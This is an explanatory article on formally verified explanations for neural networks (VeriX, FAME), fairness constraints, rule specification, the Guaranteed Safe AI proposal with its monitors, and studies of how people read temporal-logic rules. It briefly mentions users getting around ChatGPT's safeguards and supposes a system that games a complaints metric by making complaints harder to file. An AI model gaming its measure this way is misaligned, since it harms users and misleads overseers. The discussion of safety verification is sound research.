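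To find a minimal explanation, a program starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. A feature that it can free without endangering the answer remains free during all later checks. For the toy network, with R containing every possible brightness, the run looks like this:

| Pixel to free | Pixels still fixed | Can the answer change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂ and x₃ | No, s is at least 1 | x₁ becomes free |
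| x₂ | x₃ | Yes, x₁ = x₂ = 0 gives s = −1 | x₂ stays fixed |
| x₃ | x₂ | Yes, x₁ = x₃ = 0 gives s = −1 | x₃ stays fixed |

The explanation is {x₂, x₃}, the two brake lights. It is minimal because neither is enough without the other. If the program processes the pixels in the opposite order, it frees both brake lights and ends with {x₁}, the red lamp, which is both minimal and minimum. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with the same structure to show that minimal and minimum explanations differ.

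Each failed attempt also yields a counterexample. In the second row, the counterexample is an image in which the lamp and the left brake light are dark and the car drives on, so the auditor learns what would have changed the answer.

Once the program frees a pixel, it has to keep that pixel free in later checks. If it tested each pixel separately, with the other two fixed, it would find that each can vary without affecting the answer. But if all three vary together, the car may drive on.

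Both explanations of the toy image are correct, but neither gives the only reason for stopping. The car would have stopped for the brake lights even if the traffic light had been dark, and for the traffic light even if there had been no car ahead. An abductive explanation proves that some features are sufficient, but doesn't measure how much each one contributed. Someone who wants the network to stop for red lights could display {x₁} and leave out the brake lights.

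### Explanations with a proof and without one

VeriX applies this procedure to images. It calls Marabou, a solver for neural networks, for each pixel, starting with the pixels whose alteration least affects the network's confidence. For handwritten digits, this order produced explanations containing 181 of 784 pixels on average, compared with 294 with a random order.

Most popular explanation methods are faster but prove nothing. Anchors, for example, divides an image into segments and selects those that seem sufficient, based on a sample of altered images. It took 13 seconds to explain a digit, while VeriX took 175. Wu and colleagues tested 100 of its explanations for digits and 100 for road signs by combining each with 1,000 other images. Only 37 of the digit explanations and 15 of the road sign explanations preserved the answer every time. The 100% they list for VeriX in the same table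 isn't comparable, because it refers to VeriX's guarantee for small changes in brightness, not to new backgrounds. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) made a more direct comparison by checking explanations from Anchors and a similar method with a verifier, and found that at most 25% were sufficient.

### From 20 neurons to 230,000

The early experiments used tiny networks. The 2018 work used a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons to tell two digits apart. VeriX's main digit and road-sign networks had 20 ReLU neurons each, and explaining one road sign still took 14 minutes on average because VeriX calls the solver for every pixel.

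Later systems save time in different ways. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe VeriX+ in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It tries to free half of the remaining pixels in one check and divides them further only if that check fails. It also checks the pixels in a better order. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* first replaces the network with a smaller one, built so that any explanation proved for the small network also holds for the original.

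FAME mostly avoids exact solving by replacing each bend in the network with straight lines that bound it. In the toy network, h₂ is never less than x₂ + x₃ − 1, so the score is at least 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 3. For this image the bound is 3, and freeing a pixel can lower it by at most 2. FAME can therefore free one pixel but not two, since 3 − 4 is negative. The resulting explanation contains two pixels, such as the lamp and one brake light. The guarantee holds, but the explanation is larger than necessary because the lamp alone would be enough. FAME reduces this problem by recalculating the bounds after each round, and it can pass the remaining pixels to VeriX+ for an exact check.

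The table compares older and newer methods. The two rows of each pair come from the same experiment. The researchers ran the three experiments on different computers, so the times are comparable only within a pair:

| Images | Method | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | VeriX | 569 | 32 minutes |
| Road signs | VeriX+ | 356 | 4 minutes |
| Road signs | VeriX+ | 338 | 185 seconds |
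| Road signs | FAME, without exact check | 322 | 7 seconds |
| Everyday objects | Standard definition | 461 | 2.5 hours |
| Everyday objects | With a category for undecided pixels | 462 | 19 minutes |

FAME produced smaller explanations than VeriX+ on three of the four networks tested, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that it does so consistently. On the fourth, a fully connected network for road signs, FAME's explanations had 333 pixels and those of VeriX+ had 313. The exact check removes much of FAME's gain in speed. For the network in the table, it raised FAME's time from 7 to 138 seconds without making the explanation smaller.

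The last two rows come from *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), which reports tests on networks with up to 230,000 ReLU neurons. The one in the table has about 25,000. At this size the solver often runs out of time before it can decide whether the answer can change. The standard procedure then keeps the pixel fixed, as if the solver had found a counterexample. This is safe, but in these experiments the solver found no counterexamples, so all 461 pixels were in the explanation because of timeouts, and the solver had not shown that any of them mattered.

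De Palma and colleagues sort the pixels into three groups: those the solver has proved can vary without changing the answer, those for which it has found a counterexample, and those it has left undecided. In later checks the undecided pixels may vary too, so the solver can search more inputs for counterexamples. Of the 462 pixels in the new explanations, 210 had a counterexample and 252 were undecided, so an auditor can concentrate on the 210. The standard procedure took more than seven hours per image on the largest network.

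These networks are much smaller than current language models, and the two larger ones are unusually easy to verify because their developers trained them to resist small changes. Boumazouza and colleagues report the first formal explanations for a residual network, a deeper and more modern design, but note that their bounds loosen as networks get deeper. Unlike hint experiments, proofs of this kind are not practical for large language models.

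### A proof about a region

An abductive explanation holds only for the region R, which the auditor chooses. In the toy example, each pixel could take any value from 0 to 1. If each may change only by a limited amount, the explanations are different:

| Largest change to a pixel | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | The empty set |
| 0.6 | Any one of the three pixels |
| 1.0 | The red lamp, or both brake lights |

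The network and the image are the same in each row. With pixel changes of up to 0.4, the score can't fall below 0.6, so the car always stops and there is nothing to explain. With changes of up to 0.6, the left brake light alone is a correct explanation, although it wouldn't be enough if the other pixels went completely dark.

The same happens with real images. Wu and colleagues show a handwritten 0 for which every pixel is irrelevant when brightness may change by up to 1%. As this limit rises, more pixels enter the explanation, until it covers too much of the image to be informative. They suggest displaying the results for several limits as a coloured map and letting users choose. An auditor therefore has to see the limit next to the explanation, and should ask why the developer picked it.

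A limit on brightness changes is also much better suited to slight variations in lighting than to small movements. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, a change of 100%, although people would hardly notice. A proof for changes of up to 5% covers countless patterns of faint speckles that no camera will ever record, but not the shifted digit.

### Pixels are not reasons

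Even a perfect proof leaves the auditor with only a set of pixels, though some of these sets make sense. VeriX's explanations for road signs mostly cover the arrow or the number and leave out the surroundings. For a handwritten 2, the explanation also includes black background pixels, because white ones there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. This is useful because people tend to explain a digit by its strokes and forget that recognizing it also depends on the empty space.

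Wu and colleagues also explained a network that uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. The explanations included the line, but also an area of bare tarmac at the bottom of the image. The researchers suggest that the network has to check whether the line is absent there. This interpretation is plausible, but the proof covers only the pixels, not why the network uses them. A network that relied on tyre marks in the same area could have similar explanations.

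Explanations of several hundred pixels are hard to interpret, and Wu and colleagues leave the question of whether people find them useful to future work. But they found that explanations were larger on average when the network was wrong, with 399 pixels for misclassified digits and 177 for correctly classified ones. A simple classifier given the number of pixels in an explanation and the network's confidence could tell correct from incorrect answers 82% of the time on a test set with about equal numbers of both. An auditor can therefore treat an unusually large explanation as a sign that an answer is doubtful, even if they can't interpret it.

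Abductive explanations can also be defined over concepts instead of pixels. For the driving rule and image a, "red light present" alone is a minimal explanation of "stop", while a minimal explanation of "go" contains both concepts. When the rule is short, a program can compute these explanations quickly, and they are easy to read. But the proof takes the concepts as given, so it doesn't establish whether the network grounds them correctly.

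## Whether people can write the right rules and read the result

A proof that a system obeys its rules is of little use if the rules are wrong. Fairness is a good test of whether people can write the right ones. Most people agree that a lender should treat men and women alike, but they disagree about how to express this as a formula.

### A fairness rule for lenders

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, wrote such a formula for a Logic Tensor Network. They divided the women in a dataset into five risk classes, F₁ to F₅, and the men into M₁ to M₅. If default(x) means that person x will fail to repay a loan, the constraint for class i is

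∀x ∈ Fᵢ ∀y ∈ Mᵢ (default(x) ↔ default(y))

The network should make the same prediction for every woman and every man in the same class. This constraint is soft, so the trained network can still violate it.

The first test used invented data in which women and men were equally creditworthy but the records left out some of the women's errors. A network trained on these records treated the two groups differently. After further training with the five constraints, the gap between the groups, measured with an explanation method called SHAP, fell from 0.64 to less than 0.001.

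The second experiment used three public datasets, Adult (predicting income), German (credit risk) and COMPAS (whether defendants will offend again). The constraint compared men and women in Adult and German, and racial groups in COMPAS. One measure of fairness was the ratio between the two groups' shares of positive predictions, which should be at least 0.8 by a common industry rule of thumb. Before the constraints were added, the ratio was 0.4 or lower on all three datasets. Afterwards, the networks met the fairness thresholds from an earlier study by Padala and Gujar and were 7.1% more accurate on average than that study's networks. Since those networks had fairness constraints too, the comparison doesn't show how much the constraints reduced accuracy.

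Real datasets don't record how creditworthy people are, so Wagner and d'Avila Garcez formed the risk classes from the network's own predictions. They appear to have ranked each group separately and cut each ranking into five equal parts. The riskiest fifth of the women are then in the same class as the riskiest fifth of the men, even if the network predicts twice as much risk for those men. The constraint therefore pushes the network to predict default equally often for both sexes. This helps if the data exaggerate the men's risk, but it is a mistake if men really do default more often, and we can't tell from the predictions which is true.

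### What an average leaves open

*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* explains that if the program averages over all pairs, the constraint asks the two groups to default equally often on average. But the formula compares pairs of people, and this can give a different result. Take a risk class with ten women and ten men, which makes 100 pairs:

| Predicted to default | Pairs with the same prediction | Degree of truth (plain mean) |
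|---|---|---|
| 2 women and 2 men | 2 × 2 + 8 × 8 = 68 | 0.68 |
| No women and 2 men | 0 × 2 + 10 × 8 = 80 | 0.80 |

The formula has a higher degree of truth when the network treats the groups unequally, because uniform predictions within a class also raise it. An auditor who looked only at the degree of truth would prefer the less equal network. Measuring the group rates separately, as Wagner and d'Avila Garcez did, reveals the problem.

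Equal rates also don't determine which individuals the network selects. The two women predicted to default may be the two who would, or the network may have picked them by postcode. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez suggest that raising p, the setting that controls the average, would bring the constraint closer to individual fairness, because the worst-treated pair would then count most. But the formula they print averages degrees of truth instead of errors, so a higher p moves the result towards the best-treated pair. At their setting of p = 5, a network that treated half the pairs alike and the other half in opposite ways would score 0.87 out of 1.

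### Two fair rules that conflict

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women would default. One reasonable rule is that the bank should refuse the same share of men as of women. Researchers call this demographic parity. Another is that the bank should make the same errors about both: among applicants who would repay, it should refuse the same share of men as of women, and likewise among those who would default. Here are three policies, the first two of which assume that the bank can predict perfectly:

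| Policy | Men refused | Women refused | Repaying men refused | Repaying women refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse exactly those who would default | 40 | 20 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 80 |
| Refuse the 30 riskiest in each group | 30 | 30 | 0 of 60 | 10 of 80 |
| Refuse 30% of each group by lottery | 30 | 30 | 18 of 60 | 24 of 80 |

Perfect predictions satisfy the rule about errors but violate demographic parity. Refusing loans to 30 men and 30 women satisfies parity, but ten of those women would have repaid, and none of the men would have.

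The lottery satisfies both rules, and no better method can. Let t be the share of defaulters the bank refuses and f the share of repayers it refuses. The rule about errors requires t and f to be the same for men and women, so the bank refuses 0.4t + 0.6f of the men and 0.2t + 0.8f of the women. The other rule requires these two shares to be equal, which happens only if t = f. The bank then refuses people who would repay as often as people who wouldn't.

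A solver given the two rules would report no contradiction, because lending to everybody satisfies both. If somebody adds that the bank must refuse defaulters more often than repayers, the solver can prove that the three requirements are incompatible, but the proof does not show which one to drop. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that definitions of fairness can exclude one another and depend on value judgements. Their own formula shows how easy it is to make such a judgement without noticing. The same line of logic favours demographic parity if risk classes are based on rank within each group, but would let the bank refuse more men than women if the classes are based on people's true risk.

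### Exceptions, silence and vague words

Fairness rules at least cover every applicant, but most rules have gaps. The driving rule, for example, forbids the car from stopping for a fallen tree. Adding "or an obstacle" to the rule makes the car stop for a plastic bag too. If a traffic light gets stuck on red, the rule keeps the car waiting until somebody repairs the light.

Some engineers rank the rules so that the more important one applies when two conflict. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes such a rulebook for self-driving cars. If "don't hit anyone" ranks above "don't cross a solid line", the car may cross the line to avoid a cyclist. Ranking settles conflicts between existing rules, but it doesn't supply the missing rule about the tree.

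Rule writers also have to decide whether an unstated fact counts as false. It does under the closed-world assumption, which logic programs such as those in DeepProbLog use. This works for a railway timetable, where no listed train at 3:10 means there isn't one. Classical logic uses the open-world assumption, which leaves an unstated fact undetermined. That is safer for a patient's record, since the patient may have a penicillin allergy that nobody has asked about.

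The choice of default can matter more than any individual rule. The driving program defaults to "go" when it can't derive "stop". If mud covers the camera and the network detects neither a pedestrian nor a red light, the program outputs "go". A more cautious author would require positive evidence that the road is clear.

Some rules depend on words that nobody can define exactly, such as a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding only advice that the system "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way of reading beliefs out of a neural network. A developer could instead use something measurable, such as the number of complaints. Complaints may track harm well until the system is optimised to reduce them,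 at which point it can succeed by making complaints harder to file. A measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. Systems that are better at optimising therefore need more accurate specifications.

Sometimes people know what they want but can't write it in logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that lets them label examples instead. The owner of a delivery robot, for instance, labels examples of its behaviour as acceptable or not, and each label eliminates the candidate formulas that conflict with it. If each label eliminated half of the remaining candidates, 20 labels would reduce a million formulas to one. But the method can only find a formula that is among the candidates, and the owner has to label every example correctly.

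### AI with a safety guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to build entire AI systems around formal rules. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

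For a self-driving car, the world model would describe brakes, roads and pedestrians, and the specification might limit the probability of hitting someone to one in a billion per hour. The AI system can remain an opaque neural network because the verifier can check its outputs before they take effect.

The paper mainly argues that testing can't establish safety, because testers may miss a failure that an adversary later finds. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper compares AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

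The paper ranks the proposal's approaches by how much safety each would provide if it worked. For specifications, the ranking runs from a rule in ordinary language that an AI system interprets, at the lower end, to a formula that encodes everything people might want in every situation, at the top. One level in between uses logical formulas whose concepts come from neural networks, as in neuro-symbolic predictors. Reasoning shortcuts could undermine a proof about such a system.

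Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, objects that every such guarantee applies to a simplified model and not to the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his example of the Mars lander Perseverance. Engineers had verified that its software would run as designed, but no proof covered the landing itself.

Defenders accept this and answer that a model can be true without being exact. It can allow every movement a pedestrian might make up to a certain speed, rather than predict one path, and the verifier must then show that the car is safe for all of them. Such a model is hard to keep narrow enough to be useful. Suppose a pedestrian stands two metres from the road and a car will pass in two seconds. If the model allows pedestrians to run at three metres per second, this one could be in front of the car, so the car has to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement.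 If the model assumes that people look before they step out, the car can keep driving, but the assumption is sometimes false.

In a comment on the same article, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. Another comment asks how anyone could model human psychology this way, which a guarantee against manipulation would require. The second objection seems harder to answer, because physics limits how fast a pedestrian can move, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on what a conversation can persuade someone to do.

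Small errors in the model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong in any one step with probability at most ε, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Critics conclude that guarantees will be possible only over short periods. Others reply that a short guarantee can be enough if a simple backup system can always take over. The verifier then only has to prove repeatedly that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two. This works for a car that can pull over, but not for bad medical advice that a patient has already followed.

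Defenders also want a monitor that compares the world with the model and switches to the backup when the two differ. The critic who used the word "risible" approves of monitors but thinks they are pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it still is.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of the goal, so needing a specification leaves theirs no worse off. They add that AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them differ. The first reply shows only that other approaches share the problem. The second is more promising, but a person still has to decide which specification gets those cases right.

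The largest test of these ideas, a programme called Safeguarded AI, has changed direction. ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, started it under David Dalrymple and planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the agency dropped this plan because general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme now concentrates on software tools for mathematical proof, and his leading idea for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems. Under the revised programme thesis, fleets of AI agents would use these tools to produce verified software. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser to the programme, which opened a new round of applications in September 2026.

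Firewalls are a sensible place to start because engineers can state exactly which connections a firewall should block. For the same reason, a successful firewall would be little evidence that anyone can specify "harm".

### People judging formal rules

To decide whether a specification is right, a person must be able to see what it permits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant judged 30 rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid, saying whether every plan that obeys the rule wins the game, some plan that obeys it can lose, or no plan can obey it.

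The rules were in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to logical formulas. For example, F[0,20] means "at some point between step 0 and step 20". Suppose a robot wins by fetching a flag and bringing it home within 30 steps, and somebody writes

F[0,20] at_flag ∧ F[0,30] at_home

This looks right, but if the robot starts at home, it satisfies the second half at step 0 and never has to come back.

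On average, participants judged 45% of the rules correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants called rules valid more often than invalid, even when the rules allowed the team to lose. Wrongly accepting a rule is more dangerous in an audit than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets an unsafe system pass.

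Presenting the rules in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. People who knew formal methods did slightly better. But the 13 most experienced participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Siu and colleagues measured experience but did not test whether training helps. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, did so with 55 adults and a similar game, this time with only two possible answers. Two groups had to work through examples. Before answering "valid", they had to draw three winning plans that obeyed the rule, and before answering "invalid", one losing plan that obeyed it. Only one of these groups learned immediately whether its plans obeyed the rule. The results leave out participants who gave up:

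| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Drew plans, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |
| Drew plans, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Only answered | 62% | 20 minutes |

Guessing would give 50%. The differences in accuracy between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, so the exercise took up to twice as long without a clear benefit. But it lasted only one session, and longer training might work better.

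The plans people drew suggest what went wrong. Without feedback, about a third of the plans broke the rule. When a rule was invalid, the people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed it. They had understood the rule well enough to find winning plans, but a rule that allows many winning plans can still allow a losing one. One participant used a better method, looking for a counterexample, as a solver does, by imagining a robot trying to get caught.

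Hurley and colleagues therefore suggest that software could show people such borderline cases. Summaries worked well in the study of access-control rules, which is a reason to expect that the right aid can help a lot. A program can find losing plans in a game because somebody has defined losing. For a vague goal such as avoiding harm, a program can find unusual cases, but people have to judge them.

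Writing rules seems harder than reading them. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied students and researchers who already knew a related temporal logic. According to Siu and colleagues, the participants made many mistakes when translating English into formulas but did well when translating formulas into English. Understanding a formula is evidently easier than seeing everything it allows.

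Researchers rarely test whether people can write the right rules or read the result. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic makes systems interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. The neuro-symbolic studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed seldom included such tests either. Tests with people are also rare in explainable AI more broadly. In 2025 Suh and colleagues searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 0.7% reported a study with human participants.

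### Understanding, prediction and persuasion

A reader may understand an explanation well enough to name the fact that decided the case but still be unable to predict what the system will do in the next one. An explanation can also persuade people to follow a system's advice without helping them do either. Experiments that measure only trust or satisfaction can't distinguish these outcomes.

In 2019, Lage and colleagues gave people sets of rules about fictional aliens and asked them to work out what the rules implied. People took more time when there were more rules or the rules were longer, but new terms that stood for combinations of conditions slowed them most. Accuracy changed much less. The slowdown from new terms is awkward for logical systems, because programmers like to introduce such terms to keep rules short.

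Van der Waa and colleagues compared rules and examples as explanations in 2021. Participants received advice on insulin doses from a simulated system for people with diabetes. Some saw the rule behind the advice, some saw examples of similar situations, and others saw no explanation. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of which factor had decided the dose. Neither rules nor examples led to better decisions than no explanation, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

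Language models have the same effect on their users. In an experiment with 308 people that Kim and colleagues published in 2025, adding an explanation to a model's answer made people rely on it more, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the model gave sources. Solvers are good at finding contradictions, so they could be useful for highlighting them to readers. But a checker that sends contradictions back to the model for repair, as VeriCoT can, may remove the sign that would have made a reader suspicious without correcting the answer.

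Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people can also rely less on bad advice if the system makes them think first, for example by having them answer before they see its answer. But participants disliked the procedures that worked best, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI in which people performed very poorly even when they reported more trust and better understanding.

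### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that organisations base on listed high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the Act doesn't require a formula or a proof. Developers must also make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and must enable the people overseeing these systems to stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much.

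Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, so it is less clear whether the delay affects it.

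The EU's data protection law requires companies to give people meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A complete inference chain could therefore fail this test even if it were valid and faithful. The court suggested that telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A system with a logical inference layer can calculate this by changing a premise and deriving the answer again.
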